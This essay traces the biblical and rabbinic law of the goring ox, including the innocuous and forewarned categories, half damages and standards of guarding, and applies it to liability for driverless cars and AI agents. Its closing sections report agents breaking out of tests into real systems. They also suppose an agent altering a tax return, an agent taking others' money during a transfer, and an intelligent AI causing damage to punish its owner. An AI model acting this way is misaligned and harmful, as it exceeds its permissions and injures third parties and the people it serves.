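# The Goring Ox and Liability for AI Systems Known to Be Dangerous

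## What do Exodus and the Talmud rule about an ox that gores?

The law of the goring ox determines who pays when a farm animal injures a person or another animal. It comes from the Hebrew Bible, and rabbis later worked it out in detail. If the ox has no record of goring, its owner pays for part of the harm. If it has gored repeatedly and witnesses have testified to this in front of the owner, he pays for all of it.

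Rabbis and lawyers who write about artificial intelligence have returned to these rules because an ox is property that acts by itself. Unlike a cart, which does damage when somebody pushes it or parks it badly, an ox can cross a field and kill someone with no handler nearby, and the ox itself cannot be sued. Elaine Goodfriend (2017), in *The Law of the Goring Ox*, reports that modern scholars have suggested the case fascinated ancient jurists for much the same reason, since it concerns property that has a will but lacks human intelligence.

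Four main texts set out the law. Exodus 21 contains the original verses. The Mishnah, a compilation of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, covers damage by animals in the tractate Bava Kamma. The Babylonian Talmud, from roughly 450–550 CE, records rabbis' debates about the Mishnah. Maimonides, also known as Rambam, organized the resulting rules in his code, the *Mishneh Torah*, around 1176–1178.

### The verses in Exodus

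Under Exodus 21:28, when an ox kills a man or a woman, the community must stone the ox and may not eat its flesh, but the owner "is not to be punished" (in the translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts). Under verse 29, if the ox "has been in the habit of goring" and its owner was warned but failed to guard it, the owner must die as well as the ox. Verse 30 lets him redeem his life by paying whatever ransom (*kofer*) the authorities impose. The same rules apply when the victim is a child. When the victim is a slave, the community must stone the ox, and its owner must pay the slave's master thirty shekels of silver. The verse on slaves has no separate rule for an ox in the habit of goring.

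In practice the rabbis executed no one under verse 29. *Mishpatim*, an essay from the Israeli rabbinical college Yeshivat Har Etzion, gives the Talmud's argument that a human court cannot kill a man for a death he did not directly cause. God might cut his life short, but the court takes only money, which goes to the victim's heirs. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Goring Ox*, the judges always had to set a ransom. The rabbis disagreed about how to measure it. Rabbi Ishmael used the value of the victim's life, while Rabbi Akiva used the value of the owner's, since the owner was buying back his own life. Maimonides concluded from Akiva's view that if two partners own the ox and both have been warned, each owes the whole ransom.

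The payment for a slave is thirty shekels, whatever the slave was worth. In the *Guide for the Perplexed*, Maimonides connects this figure with the biblical scale for valuing persons, which has a maximum of sixty shekels, so that a slave counts as half a free man.

An ox that kills a person gets its own trial, before a court of twenty-three judges, the kind that hears capital cases. It is stoned even for a first killing, so the Talmud discusses how an ox could ever build up a record of goring people. Rav Ashi, one of the Talmud's later rabbis, answered that it might have gored three people who had not yet died of their wounds.

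If an ox kills another ox, it is not stoned. Under verse 35, the two owners "sell the live ox and divide its price", and they also divide the dead animal. Under verse 36, if people knew that the ox habitually gored and its owner failed to guard it, the owner must restore "ox for ox" and keeps the carcass.

### Older laws from Mesopotamia

Much of this was already old when Exodus took shape. The earlier laws of Eshnunna, a kingdom east of the Tigris, and of Hammurabi of Babylon both cover goring oxen. Madlik, a podcast on the weekly Torah reading, dates Hammurabi's laws to about 1755–1750 BCE. The Eshnunna laws survive on tablets that excavators found at Baghdad in 1945 and 1947. They are older than Hammurabi's, though Yaron (1988), in *The Laws of Eshnunna*, thinks nobody can establish by how much.

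Both collections put a price on a death in silver. The table converts their sums to shekels, at sixty to the mina.

| What happened | Eshnunna 53–55 | Hammurabi 250–252 | Exodus 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time gorer kills a free person | No rule | Owner owes nothing | Ox stoned, owner unpunished |
| Known gorer kills a free person | 40 shekels | 30 shekels | Ox stoned; owner's death or a ransom |
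| Ox kills a slave | 15 shekels (known gorer) | 20 shekels (known gorer) | 30 shekels, ox stoned |
| Ox kills an ox | Owners split the live ox's price and the carcass | No rule | The same split |
| Known gorer kills an ox | No rule | No rule | "Ox for ox" |

The splits in Eshnunna 53 and Exodus 21:35 are nearly identical. Yaron calls them probably the closest known parallel between a Near Eastern legal text and a biblical rule, and he attributes it to a legal practice shared across the region. Martin David, a historian of ancient law, resisted the connection, while the Assyriologist J. J. Finkelstein thought some link was undeniable but impossible to reconstruct.

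The warning to the owner is also older than Exodus. Under the laws of Eshnunna, the owner owes the forty shekels if the authorities of his city ward told him that his ox gored and he still did not guard it. The next sections apply the same condition and the same sums to the owner of a vicious dog. Under Hammurabi's laws, the owner pays if he knew about his ox and, in the wording that Yaron quotes in *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws* (1966), "did not screen its horns, (or) did not tie up his ox". Yaron stresses that this knowledge must come from an official warning. A private suspicion that the animal was bad-tempered would not be enough.

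The executions are new in Exodus. Neither Babylonian collection prescribes death for the ox or its owner, and Goodfriend traces the difference to the biblical belief that homicide pollutes the land until the killer dies. She also doubts that courts saw many such cases. Of the thousands of court documents that survive from the ancient Near East, only one concerns an actual ox that killed another ox, a tablet from Nuzi in modern Iraq dating from about 1500 BCE. She knows of no rabbinic text that records a real killing by an ox. Jurists may therefore have dealt with these cases more than farmers did, which would help explain why the rabbis later drew such fine distinctions between them.

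### Half damages and full damages

The rabbis read the ox as an example and apply their rules to injuries as well as deaths caused by any animal or bird that a person owns. Goring also stands for a group of unusual and aggressive acts, which Mishnah Bava Kamma 1:4 lists as goring, pushing with the body, biting, crouching on things to crush them, and kicking. Animals are not prone to these acts by nature, but they are prone to eat food they find and to break things as they walk, so an owner who is liable for that sort of damage pays in full from the first time.

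For the aggressive acts, the owner's liability depends on the animal's record. If the ox has no established record, it is innocuous (*shor tam*), and its owner owes half damages, which the injured party can collect only from the value of that ox. If witnesses have testified in the owner's presence that the ox gored repeatedly, it is forewarned (*shor mu'ad*), and the owner owes full damages from the best of his property. Obadiah of Bertinoro, a fifteenth-century rabbi whose commentary accompanies most editions of the Mishnah, finds the rule for forewarned oxen in the words "ox for ox", because verse 36 does not limit the payment to the body of the animal that gored.

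Suppose an ox worth 100 kills an ox worth 400, and the carcass sells for 40. The dead ox's owner keeps the carcass, so his loss is 360. If the goring ox was innocuous, its owner owes half the loss, 180, but only up to the value of the goring ox. The dead ox's owner therefore collects 100 and bears the other 260. If the goring ox was forewarned, its owner owes the full 360, regardless of what the ox is worth.

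Maimonides gives a similar case, in which half the damage is 50 and the ox that did it is worth 20. The ox's owner may answer, "Here is the ox that caused the damage. Take it and depart." Maimonides adds that the owner may do so even if the ox is worth only a single dinar.

Half damages differ slightly from what verse 35 orders. Under a literal split of the same case, the live ox would be sold for 100 and the carcass for 40, and each man would get 70. Let L be the value of the live ox, V the value of the dead ox before it was gored, and C the value of the carcass. The literal split leaves the victim with (L + C)/2. Half damages, ignoring the cap, leave him with the carcass and half his loss, C + (V − C)/2, which is (V + C)/2. The two amounts are equal only when L equals V, that is, when the oxen were equally valuable to begin with. The literal rule works badly when the goring ox was the more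 valuable one, because the victim can profit. If an ox worth 1,000 kills one worth 100, the victim gets more than 500, which gives him a reason to want it to happen again.

The rabbis resolved this by taking the verse to describe oxen of equal value. The Mishnah's phrase for this case, quoted in the Jewish Encyclopedia, is "this is the ox of the Torah". From it they drew two general rules, that the owner pays half the damage and that the payment can never exceed the value of the goring ox. Yaron doubts that the verse meant this. He thinks the original limit was more likely half the value of the surviving ox, which would be 50 in the worked example. The biblical scholar Moshe Greenberg agreed with the rabbis that the verse was always about sharing the loss equally. Yaron hesitates to read a Talmudic solution back into the verse, and the wording seems to favour him, since it divides prices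 and never mentions a loss.

The rabbis also departed from the plain meaning of verse 36, which has the owner of the goring ox hand over a live ox and take the dead one. In rabbinic law, the dead ox's owner keeps the carcass, and the goring ox's owner pays him the difference in money. If the live ox is worth 400 and the carcass 40, the goring ox's owner loses 360 either way.

If an ox wounds a person without killing him, its owner again pays half or full damages, but only for the injury itself, measured by the drop in the person's value. The owner owes nothing for pain, lost work, medical costs or shame, all of which a human attacker would have to pay for. He also owes nothing if the person was hurt after walking onto his land. Maimonides explains this by having the owner reply that the person would not have been harmed if he had stayed out.

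Rabbis first had to settle how to tell the two kinds of ox apart. They also argued about why the two payments differ and how well an owner must guard each kind.

### How an ox becomes forewarned, and how it stops

In Mishnah Bava Kamma 2:4, two second-century rabbis, Yehuda and Meir, disagree about when an ox counts as forewarned. Rabbi Yehuda requires witnesses to have testified that it gored on three different days. Rabbi Meir requires three gorings, which may all fall on one day. The law follows Rabbi Yehuda, so Maimonides rules that an ox that gores a hundred times in a single day is still innocuous.

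Witnesses must testify to the gorings before a court, with the owner present. If the owner is overseas or cannot understand a warning, as with a child or someone who is mentally incompetent, the court appoints a guardian for the ox and warns the guardian instead. The guardian must then pay if the ox later does harm. Maimonides leaves undecided whether an ox is forewarned if three pairs of witnesses, one for each goring, all come on the same day. The owner pays half damages for each goring used to establish that the ox is forewarned, and full damages from the next goring on.

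Forewarned status is also limited to the kind of victim or the circumstances in the ox's record. Under Mishnah Bava Kamma 4:2, an ox may be forewarned for its own species but innocuous for others, for people but not animals, or for calves but not grown cattle. Its owner pays in full for the kind of victim it has a record of goring and half for the rest. Rabbi Yehuda's students asked him about an ox that was forewarned only for the Sabbath, and he ruled that its owner pays in full on Sabbaths and half on weekdays. Bertinoro suggests that such an ox may gore on the Sabbath because a day without work has made it overbearing, or because it fails to recognise people in their good clothes.

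Maimonides adds more patterns. An ox that gores on three occasions when it hears a ram's horn is forewarned for ram's horns. One that gores every second ox it meets, on alternate days, is forewarned for alternate days. If it gores an ox, a donkey and a camel on three successive days, it is forewarned for all three species. But an ox that gores on the fifteenth of one month, the sixteenth of the next and the seventeenth of the one after is not yet forewarned, because the date has moved forward by a day only twice. The pattern needs a third such step, in a fourth month.

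Some oxen's goring records fit more than one pattern. If an ox gores three oxen on three days, then a donkey, then a camel, it could be forewarned for oxen alone or for all three species. Maimonides leaves the question undecided and rules that in such a doubt the owner pays half the damages. But if the victim has already seized property worth the full damages, the court will not make him return it.

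An ox can also become innocuous again. Rabbi Yehuda required three days of restraint, which Bertinoro takes to mean three days on which it saw other oxen and left them alone. Rabbi Meir required that children be able to pet the ox and play with it without being gored, and the law follows him. The law took the more demanding test both for acquiring the dangerous status and for losing it. For the ox that gores on the Sabbath, Yehuda likewise required three Sabbaths without goring, while Maimonides has the children play with it on the Sabbath. An ox that stops goring but still butts becomes innocuous only for goring. Selling an ox also makes it innocuous again.

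### Animals that are forewarned from the start

Mishnah Bava Kamma 1:4 treats some animals as forewarned even if they have never hurt anyone, so the owner of a lion pays full damages for its first mauling. The animals are the wolf, the lion, the bear, the leopard, the snake and the *bardelas*, whose identity the Talmud discusses. Rabbi Eliezer held that tame ones were not forewarned, except for the snake, which always was. His view did not become law, and in Maimonides' code a domesticated lion is as forewarned as a wild one.

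Goodfriend thinks that the bull may belong on the list as well, though the rabbis did not include it. The Hebrew *shor* can mean either a bull or an ox in the strict sense, a castrated male. The biblical scholar Gary Rendsburg translates it as "bull" because he considers oxen too docile to become habitual gorers. Goodfriend argues that the leniency of verse 28 makes better sense if the animal was an ox, from which no one expected violence. Everybody knows that bulls are dangerous, she reasons, so a law about bulls would hardly let the owner off after a first death. If she is right, the owner of a bull was never entitled to that leniency, and his animal was forewarned from birth.

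## Why does a warning raise what the owner owes?

Rav Pappa and Rav Huna son of Rav Yehoshua, two Babylonian rabbis of the fourth century, disagreed about what half damages are for. The Talmud records their dispute at Bava Kamma 15a–b. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 15*, a page on a Talmud-study website, has a translation and summary of the passage.

Rav Pappa thought oxen are not safe by nature. An owner has to guard even an ox with a clean record, so by rights he should pay for everything it gores. The Torah halves his payment as a leniency, because nobody has warned him yet. Rav Huna thought ordinary oxen are safe. Their owners have no duty to guard them against goring, so by rights they should pay nothing the first time. The half they do pay is a fine, which the Torah imposes so that they will watch their oxen anyway.

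For Rav Pappa, then, the warning ends a discount. For Rav Huna, it makes the owner liable for compensation that he never owed before.

The rabbis tried to settle whether half damages are compensation or a fine by asking what happens when an owner confesses. In rabbinic law, a person who admits that he owes compensation has to pay it, but nobody pays a fine on his own admission. A mishnah in tractate Ketubot rules that a man who admits that his ox killed someone's ox must pay. This would support Rav Pappa, but the mishnah may only be about forewarned oxen. The same mishnah ends with the principle that anyone who pays more than the damage he caused does not pay on his own admission. If half damages were also a fine, the principle should have covered people who pay less than the damage too. The Talmud's editors call this a conclusive refutation of Rav Huna, but they still rule in the next line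 that the law follows his view.

They explain the contradiction with an exception. If pebbles kicked up by a walking animal break something, the animal's owner pays half the damage, and by tradition this payment is compensation. The mishnah could not state a general rule about people who pay less than the damage, because it would have been wrong about pebbles.

Half damages are therefore a fine, so an owner who confesses to a first goring that no witness can prove owes nothing. If the ox was forewarned, an owner who confesses pays in full. The exemption for a first goring fits badly with the purpose Rav Huna gave for the fine, because the owner pays nothing for a goring that only he saw, and it doesn't count towards the ox's record, which depends on witnesses.

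The ruling also limited where victims could collect, because only ordained judges could impose fines and rabbis received ordination only in the Land of Israel. The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Kamma Daf 15a* gives the Talmud's examples of a dog that ate lambs and a cat that ate a large chicken, both unusual enough to count as goring. Babylonian courts would not collect for either, but they let a victim keep any of the owner's property he had already seized. The victim could also insist on a hearing in the Land of Israel.

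### The ox's habit or the owner's notice

At Bava Kamma 24a, the rabbis ask whether the three days of testimony are meant to establish the ox's habit or to put its owner on notice. The answer decides the case that Maimonides left open, in which three pairs of witnesses all testify on one day about gorings on three different days. Their testimony shows that the ox has a habit, but the owner can say he has only just heard about it.

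The rabbis look for the answer in a rule about lying witnesses, which Hadran's *Bava Kamma 24* sets out. Witnesses who conspire to make a man pay must pay what they tried to cost him. If all three pairs of witnesses against an ox turn out to be liars, they share the extra half of the damages that they tried to add by making the ox forewarned. If the pairs had come on separate days, this would be unfair to the first pair, who could say they had no idea anyone else would follow. So they must all have come on the same day, and if testimony on one day is enough, it must be about the ox.

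Rav Kahana objected that even on a single day, the last pair of witnesses could say that they had come only to make the owner pay half damages. The rabbis gave three replies. One was that the witnesses may have been seen signalling to each other. Rav Ashi suggested that they may have come in one after another. Ravina replied that the witnesses recognized the owner but could not tell which ox had gored. Half damages come only from the body of the ox that gored, so these witnesses could not have been seeking half damages. They were in effect warning the owner that some ox in his herd gores, and he then has to guard all of his cattle.

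Hadran's summary takes the discussion to show that the testimony is about the ox. Maimonides' doubt suggests that he was less sure.

The owner must be present in court for the testimony, so notice clearly matters to some extent. But testimony he hears outside court does not count, even though he would learn just as much from it. Rabbi Moshe Taragin, who teaches at Yeshivat Har Etzion, thinks this is a sign of something more formal than notice. In *Is the Mu'ad Process Purely Empirical?*, he considers three possibilities: the gorings might reveal a tendency in the ox, create one, or serve as steps in a legal procedure that gives the ox a new status.

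Taragin's best evidence that an ox becomes forewarned through a legal procedure is a ruling by the Ri, a medieval commentator, that only gorings for which the owner has to pay count. An ox that gores three ownerless animals on three days is still legally innocuous, even though it is clearly dangerous. Taragin also cites Maimonides' view that only ordained judges can make an ox forewarned. The line of ordination has since died out, so on this view no ox can become forewarned today.

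The rule about separate days is weaker evidence. Rabbi Meir argued that if three gorings spread over three days prove that an ox is dangerous, three in one day must be even stronger proof. Rabbi Yehuda may have rejected this because he cared about procedure, but some medieval commentators thought his reason was that an ox that gores three times in one day may be ill or temporarily agitated.

If becoming forewarned is partly a formality, half damages are harder to explain by probability alone. Tosafot, the medieval commentaries printed alongside the Talmud, ask why an ox with three proven gorings should ever stay at half payment because of when the witnesses came. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *The 50% Payment of a Tam Animal*, another of Taragin's lectures, gives an answer based on an idea of Rabbi Soloveitchik's. It says that an owner owes compensation only for harm by something the law classes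 as a menace (*mazik*), and that an ordinary ox is not in that class, however it behaves, until a court puts it there. I find this persuasive about the procedure, but it doesn't explain why the Torah chose repeated goring as the criterion. The obvious reason is that an ox that has gored three times is likely to gore again.

### How well must the owner guard the ox?

An owner can also avoid payment if he guarded his ox well enough. The mishnah at Bava Kamma 45b describes an owner who tied up his ox or locked it in properly, but it got out and did damage. This is reduced guarding, such as a gate that would hold in an ordinary wind. Superior guarding would also hold in unusual conditions. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 45* gives four opinions about what the owner in the mishnah owes.

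| Opinion | If the ox was innocuous | If the ox was forewarned |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbi Meir | Half damages | Full damages |
| Rabbi Yehuda | Half damages | Nothing |
| Rabbi Eliezer ben Yaakov | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rabbi Eliezer | Not discussed | Full damages, however well he guarded it |

Rabbi Yehuda's opinion is unusual because he requires less care with the more dangerous animal. He assumes, like Rav Huna, that oxen are normally under control. Since the Torah still makes the owner of an innocuous ox pay, he reasons that it must require superior guarding from him. Verse 36 says that the owner of a forewarned ox "has not secured it", which looks like a second demand for superior guarding. But under a rabbinic rule of interpretation, two expansions in a row amount to a restriction, so the second demand lowers the standard and reduced guarding is enough. The word "it" confines this leniency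 to the forewarned ox.

Rabbi Meir starts from Rav Pappa's assumption that oxen are not normally under control. On that assumption, the liability of an innocuous ox's owner implies that he owes only reduced guarding, and verse 36 raises the standard to superior guarding for a forewarned ox. Because the Torah uses the word "goring" about both kinds of ox, Rabbi Meir requires superior guarding for both. Rabbi Eliezer ben Yaakov uses the same link between the verses but starts from Rabbi Yehuda's conclusion, so he requires only reduced guarding for both.

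Taragin offers a reason for Rabbi Yehuda's result that does not depend on counting expansions. Compensation depends on the owner's negligence, so an owner who took ordinary care does not owe it. The fine for an innocuous ox does not depend on negligence, so he owes it even if he took ordinary care. He is exempt only if he did everything he could and the goring was truly beyond his control.

Maimonides follows Rabbi Yehuda. But Rav Adda bar Ahava, one of the Talmud's rabbis, had argued that a forewarned ox still has an innocuous element, so reduced guarding exempts the owner only from the half of the damages that the warning added. Rabbenu Asher, a medieval authority, agreed. According to the notes on Sefaria, those who held this view saw no reason to treat the owner of a known gorer more leniently than the owner of an ordinary ox. Suppose an ox worth 400 breaks through a properly locked gate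 and does 200 of damage. If the ox was innocuous, its owner owes 100. If it was forewarned, he owes nothing according to Maimonides and 100 according to Rabbenu Asher.

Even Maimonides holds that an owner still owes half damages if an ox forewarned for its right horn but not its left escapes despite proper guarding and gores with either horn.

### The duty to remove a known hazard

Rabbi Eliezer held that no safeguard is adequate for a forewarned ox "other than slaughtering it with a knife" (Sefaria translation). At Bava Kamma 46a, Rabba derives this from verse 36, reading "has not secured it" to mean that the owner can no longer secure it. Abaye replies that the Torah uses the same kind of phrase about a man who digs a pit and does "not cover it", yet everyone agrees that covering the pit exempts him.

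Abaye thinks Rabbi Eliezer had a different reason. Rabbi Natan taught that nobody may keep a vicious dog or an unstable ladder in his house, because Deuteronomy 22:8 forbids bringing "blood into your house". On this view, an owner who builds a better fence for his forewarned ox is still at fault for keeping it.

Rabbi Eliezer lost the argument about payment, but Rabbi Natan's rule still applied outside that question. Babylonian courts could not collect half damages, but they excommunicated the owner until he got rid of the danger, whether or not the victim took his case to the Land of Israel. Maimonides exempts the owner of a forewarned ox from payment if the ox was properly guarded, but he also calls slaughtering the animal a religious duty.

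The courts' power to order a slaughter was narrower. Hadran's *Bava Kamma 23* includes a ruling about goats that did damage while waiting in the market for the butcher. The court warned their owner two or three times and, if he ignored the warnings, told him to slaughter them at once. According to Hadran's translation, the court could do this only because he was going to slaughter them anyway.

The rabbis also discuss a man who sets someone else's dog on a third person. The dog's owner can say that he did nothing. The counterargument is that he knew his dog was easy to provoke and should not have kept it. The rabbis do not reach a firm answer.

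### Strict liability, negligence or both?

Modern scholars have tried to fit these rules into two categories, negligence and strict liability. Shana Schick, in *Negligence and Strict Liability in the Babylonian and Palestinian Talmuds*, defines negligence as creating a foreseeable risk of unreasonable injury without taking the precautions expected of a reasonable person. Under strict liability, people pay for harm even when they are not at fault.

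Most scholars of Jewish law base liability for damage on negligence, according to Yuval Sinai and Benjamin Shmueli (2020) in *Maimonides and Contemporary Tort Theory*. They include Asher Gulak, Chaim Tchernowitz and Shalom Albeck, who tried to derive every detail of the law of damages from fault. Zerah Warhaftig disagreed and found a second basis in ownership, which can make a person liable without fault. Sinai and Shmueli think Maimonides' standard of care varies between negligence and strict liability, depending on whether a person's property did the damage, he injured someone himself, or he damaged someone's property himself.

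Liability for the forewarned ox fits a negligence standard well. The owner pays in full if he failed to guard the ox and, in Maimonides' code, pays nothing if he locked it up properly. Strict liability would make him pay even then, a position only Rabbi Eliezer clearly takes. The common-law scienter rule is roughly the reverse, since knowing about the danger makes the keeper strictly liable.

The innocuous ox is much harder for Albeck to explain. If Rav Huna is right that its owner had no duty to guard it, it is hard to say what the owner did wrong, yet he still pays half the damages. Gulak avoided this problem by treating fines as exceptions to the ordinary law of damages. He may be right, but this excludes half damages from the theory instead of explaining them. The law seems to me better described as a mixture of something close to strict liability for a small sum before the warning and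 negligence liability for a large sum after it.

The Mishnah holds a person liable for what he breaks in his sleep, which sounds strict, but excuses one who trips over a jug in the street and breaks it. Schick thinks this mixture of strict liability and fault developed over time. Her *Bava Kamma*, an essay for general readers, argues that early Babylonian rabbis leaned towards strict liability while those in Palestine looked for fault, and that the Babylonians also came to look for fault from the fourth generation on. Her main examples are about harm that people cause directly rather than through their animals, so they are only indirect evidence about oxen.

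Michael Abraham, in *On the Obligation to Pay for Damage Caused by One's Property*, says that later rabbinic authorities all require an owner to pay only if the property is his and he was negligent in guarding it. They disagree about whether the ownership or the negligence creates the debt. The answer decides who wins when nobody knows how the ox got out, because it determines who has the burden of proof. If negligence creates the debt, the victim has to prove it, but if ownership does, the owner has to prove that he guarded the ox properly.

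### What the two payments encourage owners to do

Sinai and Shmueli find two aims in Maimonides' philosophical account of damages, to right wrongs and to prevent harm. How well do the two payments prevent harm?

Suppose an ox is worth 100 and would do 360 of damage if it gored. While it is innocuous, the chance of this is one in fifty each year. Because of the cap, the owner would pay only 100, so his expected cost is 100/50, or 2 a year, while the expected harm is 360/50, or 7.2. He has no financial reason to spend more than 2 a year on guarding, although preventing the harm altogether would be worth up to 7.2. The gap is wider for cheap animals that can do a lot of damage, because the owner never loses more than the animal.

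Now suppose the ox has become forewarned and the chance has risen to one in four. The expected payment is 360/4, or 90 a year, for an animal worth 100. The owner could reasonably decide to slaughter it, as Rabbi Eliezer wanted. But under Maimonides' rule he can also avoid the whole payment with a properly locked gate. He then has a strong reason to build the gate but no financial reason to build a better one, even if the ox sometimes breaks out. Under Rabbenu Asher's rule he would still owe half the damages, so he has a reason to do more.

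He could also sell the ox, which would make it innocuous again, but the buyer might cancel the sale. Rav held that a buyer who finds that the ox gores can do this, because the buyer wanted it for work. Shmuel let the seller answer that he had sold it for meat.

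## Who has applied the ox to AI, and what do they conclude?

In *From Mishpatim to MobileEye* (February 2019), Daniel Nevins, a rabbi who writes on Jewish law for the American Conservative movement, uses the forewarned ox to think about driverless cars. He asks who should pay if he sends an autonomous car to the store and it injures someone on the way. He finds the rule about known gorers hard to apply to a car, where the blame might lie with the passenger, the dealer, the manufacturer or the programmer.

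Nevins also considered a case from the Talmud in which a chicken hops about with a string caught on its foot and the string breaks things. The chicken's owner pays at most half the damage if the string got caught by accident, but a person who tied it on pays in full. On this reasoning, a programmer who "tied the string" should pay for the crash, but Nevins doubted that liability could extend to a programmer whose algorithm fails years later in one car out of millions. "I don't know the answer yet," he wrote. He tentatively suggested that the person closest to the action should pay at least part, and could then sue whoever made the system defective.

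Four months later the movement's law committee approved Nevins's responsum, a formal answer to a question of Jewish law, by 18 votes to none. In the responsum, *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), he says that AI currently works like a tool, or perhaps like an animal whose owner is responsible "to a greater or lesser extent depending on typical performance". Either way, a person is responsible, because the machine has no legal obligations and no free will. He also asks whether the distinction between innocuous and forewarned animals should apply to machines, but he does not decide this in his formal rulings, since they deal with Sabbath work, life-and-death decisions and ritual.

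Nevins comes closest to applying the rule in a footnote. Since an owner who confesses to a first goring owes nothing, he infers that the owner of an autonomous car who reports its accident to the authorities might also owe nothing. This would matter little on a busy road, where other people see the crash, but it could matter a lot for software whose logs only the operator can read. Operators would have a reason to report accidents, but their victims would go unpaid.

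For driverless cars, Nevins relies on a 2018 article by two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka. An earlier authority, Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, held that a person who starts a car or a motorized plow is liable for what it does even after he takes his hands off the controls. Sprung and Malka thought an autonomous car was different because its user cannot anticipate what it will do, and they concluded that users should not have to pay for freak accidents. Grossman (2024) gives two of their grounds in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*. They argued that nobody is liable without some fault, and that using a car the proper authorities consider safe is not a fault. They also argued that a person does not become liable for conduct that society accepts as normal.

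The first ground is hard to reconcile with half damages, which an owner can owe without being at fault. Sprung and Malka's conclusion is also limited to the person in the seat and doesn't settle what the car's owner or manufacturer might owe.

### Ox, pit, fire or tool?

Exodus also makes people pay for damage caused by pits they leave uncovered and by fires that spread. The rabbis gave each category its own exemptions, so anyone applying the rules for forewarned oxen to an AI system first has to show that it belongs in the ox category. Jewish Vues' *AI and Bava Kamma* finds that AI somewhat resembles all three: it is code sitting on a computer, like a pit; it may be able to travel between computers, like a fire; and it makes choices, like an animal. Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a study sheet for teachers, instead distinguishes the categories by how much control the owner has. The pit is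 under its owner's direct control, the ox is somewhat unpredictable, and the fire is completely unpredictable.

The choice changes both who pays and how much. Suppose a robot worth 100 wrecks 360 worth of machinery in a neighbor's warehouse.

| If the robot counts as | Who is responsible | What that person owes |
|---|---|---|
| An innocuous ox | Its owner | 100, because half the damage is 180 but the robot is worth only 100 |
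| A forewarned ox | Its owner | 360 |
| A pit | Whoever made the hazard | Nothing, because a pit creates liability for people and animals but not for equipment |
| A fire | Whoever started it | 360 if the machinery stood in the open, nothing if it was covered |
| A tool | The person using it | 360 |

Some of these exemptions produce odd results for software. As Jewish Vues points out, if AI counts as a pit and causes a car crash, nobody owes anything for the damaged vehicle. If it counts as a fire, financial records may be treated as concealed goods, which are exempt. Neither category seems to create liability in one of the essay's own examples, in which an agent breaks into the tax authority's systems and alters someone's return.

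The essay's example of a tool is a gun. The manufacturer might be responsible if it malfunctions, but otherwise the shooter is. The comparison works well when the user meant to do harm, as with computer viruses, which Rabbi Shaul Moshe Alter discusses in a recent book on software. He suggests that a person who deliberately releases a virus is liable either because it is like a fire, which does its damage somewhere else, or because it is a moving pit. The Talmud applies the idea of a moving pit to a man who ties an ownerless string to a chicken's foot. The case is harder when a user asks an AI for something harmless. Jewish Vues gives the example of telling an agent to move money between your own accounts and finding that it has also taken money from other people's. The essay says there may be room to treat that agent as an animal.

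In November 2026, Yoni Genende's *Why AI Agents Lack Morality Despite Their Complex Behaviour* used the goring ox to blame the makers of AI agents, after agents had broken out of OpenAI's tests and into real systems. But the biblical rule holds the ox's owner liable, and there is no rule for the man who bred it. This makes little difference in the cases Genende describes, because OpenAI both built and tested the agents. If a developer sells an agent to a customer who puts it to work, the ox rule suggests that the customer is liable. The pit looks like a better precedent for holding the developer liable, since liability for a pit starts with making the hazard. Sefaria's study sheet likens building an unsafe model or dataset to digging a pit.

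Other Jewish writers argue for human responsibility without using the law of damages. Goltz, Zeleznikow and Dowdeswell (2020), in *From the Tree of Knowledge and the Golem of Prague*, discuss autonomous cars but argue from Adam and Eve and from the golem, a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend. They conclude that existing legal persons should keep legal control of artificial agents, and that human beings should take ultimate moral responsibility for the choices of the agents they employ. They worry that granting moral personhood to machines would weaken people's own capacity to develop as moral persons. Their conclusion rules out blaming the car but does not help a court choose between the developer, the deployer and the passenger, who are all persons already.

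### What if the system is too intelligent to be an ox?

The Mishnah records a complaint by the Sadducees, a Jewish sect that disputed the Pharisees' rulings. They asked why a man must pay for damage by his ox but not for damage by his slave. The Pharisees answered that a slave has intelligence, so if his master angered him, he could burn somebody's heap of grain to make the master pay.

Grossman applies this reasoning to an AI system with human-level intelligence and concludes that the owner cannot be liable, because the system might do damage to punish its owner. He also sees no technical basis for charging the creator once the creator has handed the system over to someone else.

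Grossman then gives what he calls a powerful policy argument for liability. If nobody pays, nobody has an incentive to design and deploy these systems safely. Jewish law has sometimes accommodated arguments like this. Courts collect for certain kinds of indirect damage, and some authorities explain this as a penalty that the rabbis introduced because the harm was common. Grossman also cites a contemporary Israeli judge, Rabbi Mendel Shafran, who let a family sue a negligent obstetrician in secular court because he feared that doctors could otherwise be careless with religious patients without having to pay damages. But other authorities refuse to extend the old penalties beyond the cases in the Talmud, so a rabbi who wanted to hold an AI developer liable on this basis would probably need a new enactment.

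Jewish Vues shows that even comparing AI to a slave might leave the owner liable. Rabbi Meir Auerbach, in the nineteenth century, held that the Torah makes a master pay for damage his slave causes, and that the rabbis later exempted masters to prevent mischief. The essay presumes that this exemption would not cover AI, so the owner would pay. Karelitz held that the Torah never made the master liable, in which case the owner of an AI system would be exempt too.

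Another problem with exempting the owner is that an AI system's victim would collect from nobody. A slave still owes for the damage he does and must pay once he is free, but an AI system is never freed and earns no wages. The exemption would also cover only the most capable systems, which can probably do the most harm.

### Does the law need the ox to have a will?

An ox gores because it wants to. If the special rules for oxen depend on the animal's will, they should not apply to software, which wants nothing. The forum post *Could this passage have any relevance to artificial intelligence* has this problem when it translates the ox in the habit of goring as "a habitually malicious AI". Nevins also describes the category of goring as malicious damage, and it is not obvious that a program can be malicious.

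Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, accept that robots and animals share some characteristics but think analogies with animals are misleading about legal liability. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) replies that only some of their criticisms are valid. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects to comparing machines with dogs because people engineer machines.

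The best reply from Jewish law is a definition by Maimonides, which Nevins quotes in a footnote. The definition depends on whether an act is usual for the animal's kind or has become a habit of that animal, and we can ask that about a program without deciding whether the program has a will.

Sprung and Malka found another reply in Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century commentator, who compares two animals working on the Sabbath. An ox yoked to a plow is under the plowman's control, "no more than a tool in the hands of an artisan" in Nevins' translation. A loaded donkey walks of its own accord and pays only some attention to its driver. The animals differ in how closely a person controls them, and by that measure a driverless car is more like the donkey. Nahmanides was explaining Sabbath labor, though, so the passage only indirectly supports a rule about damages.

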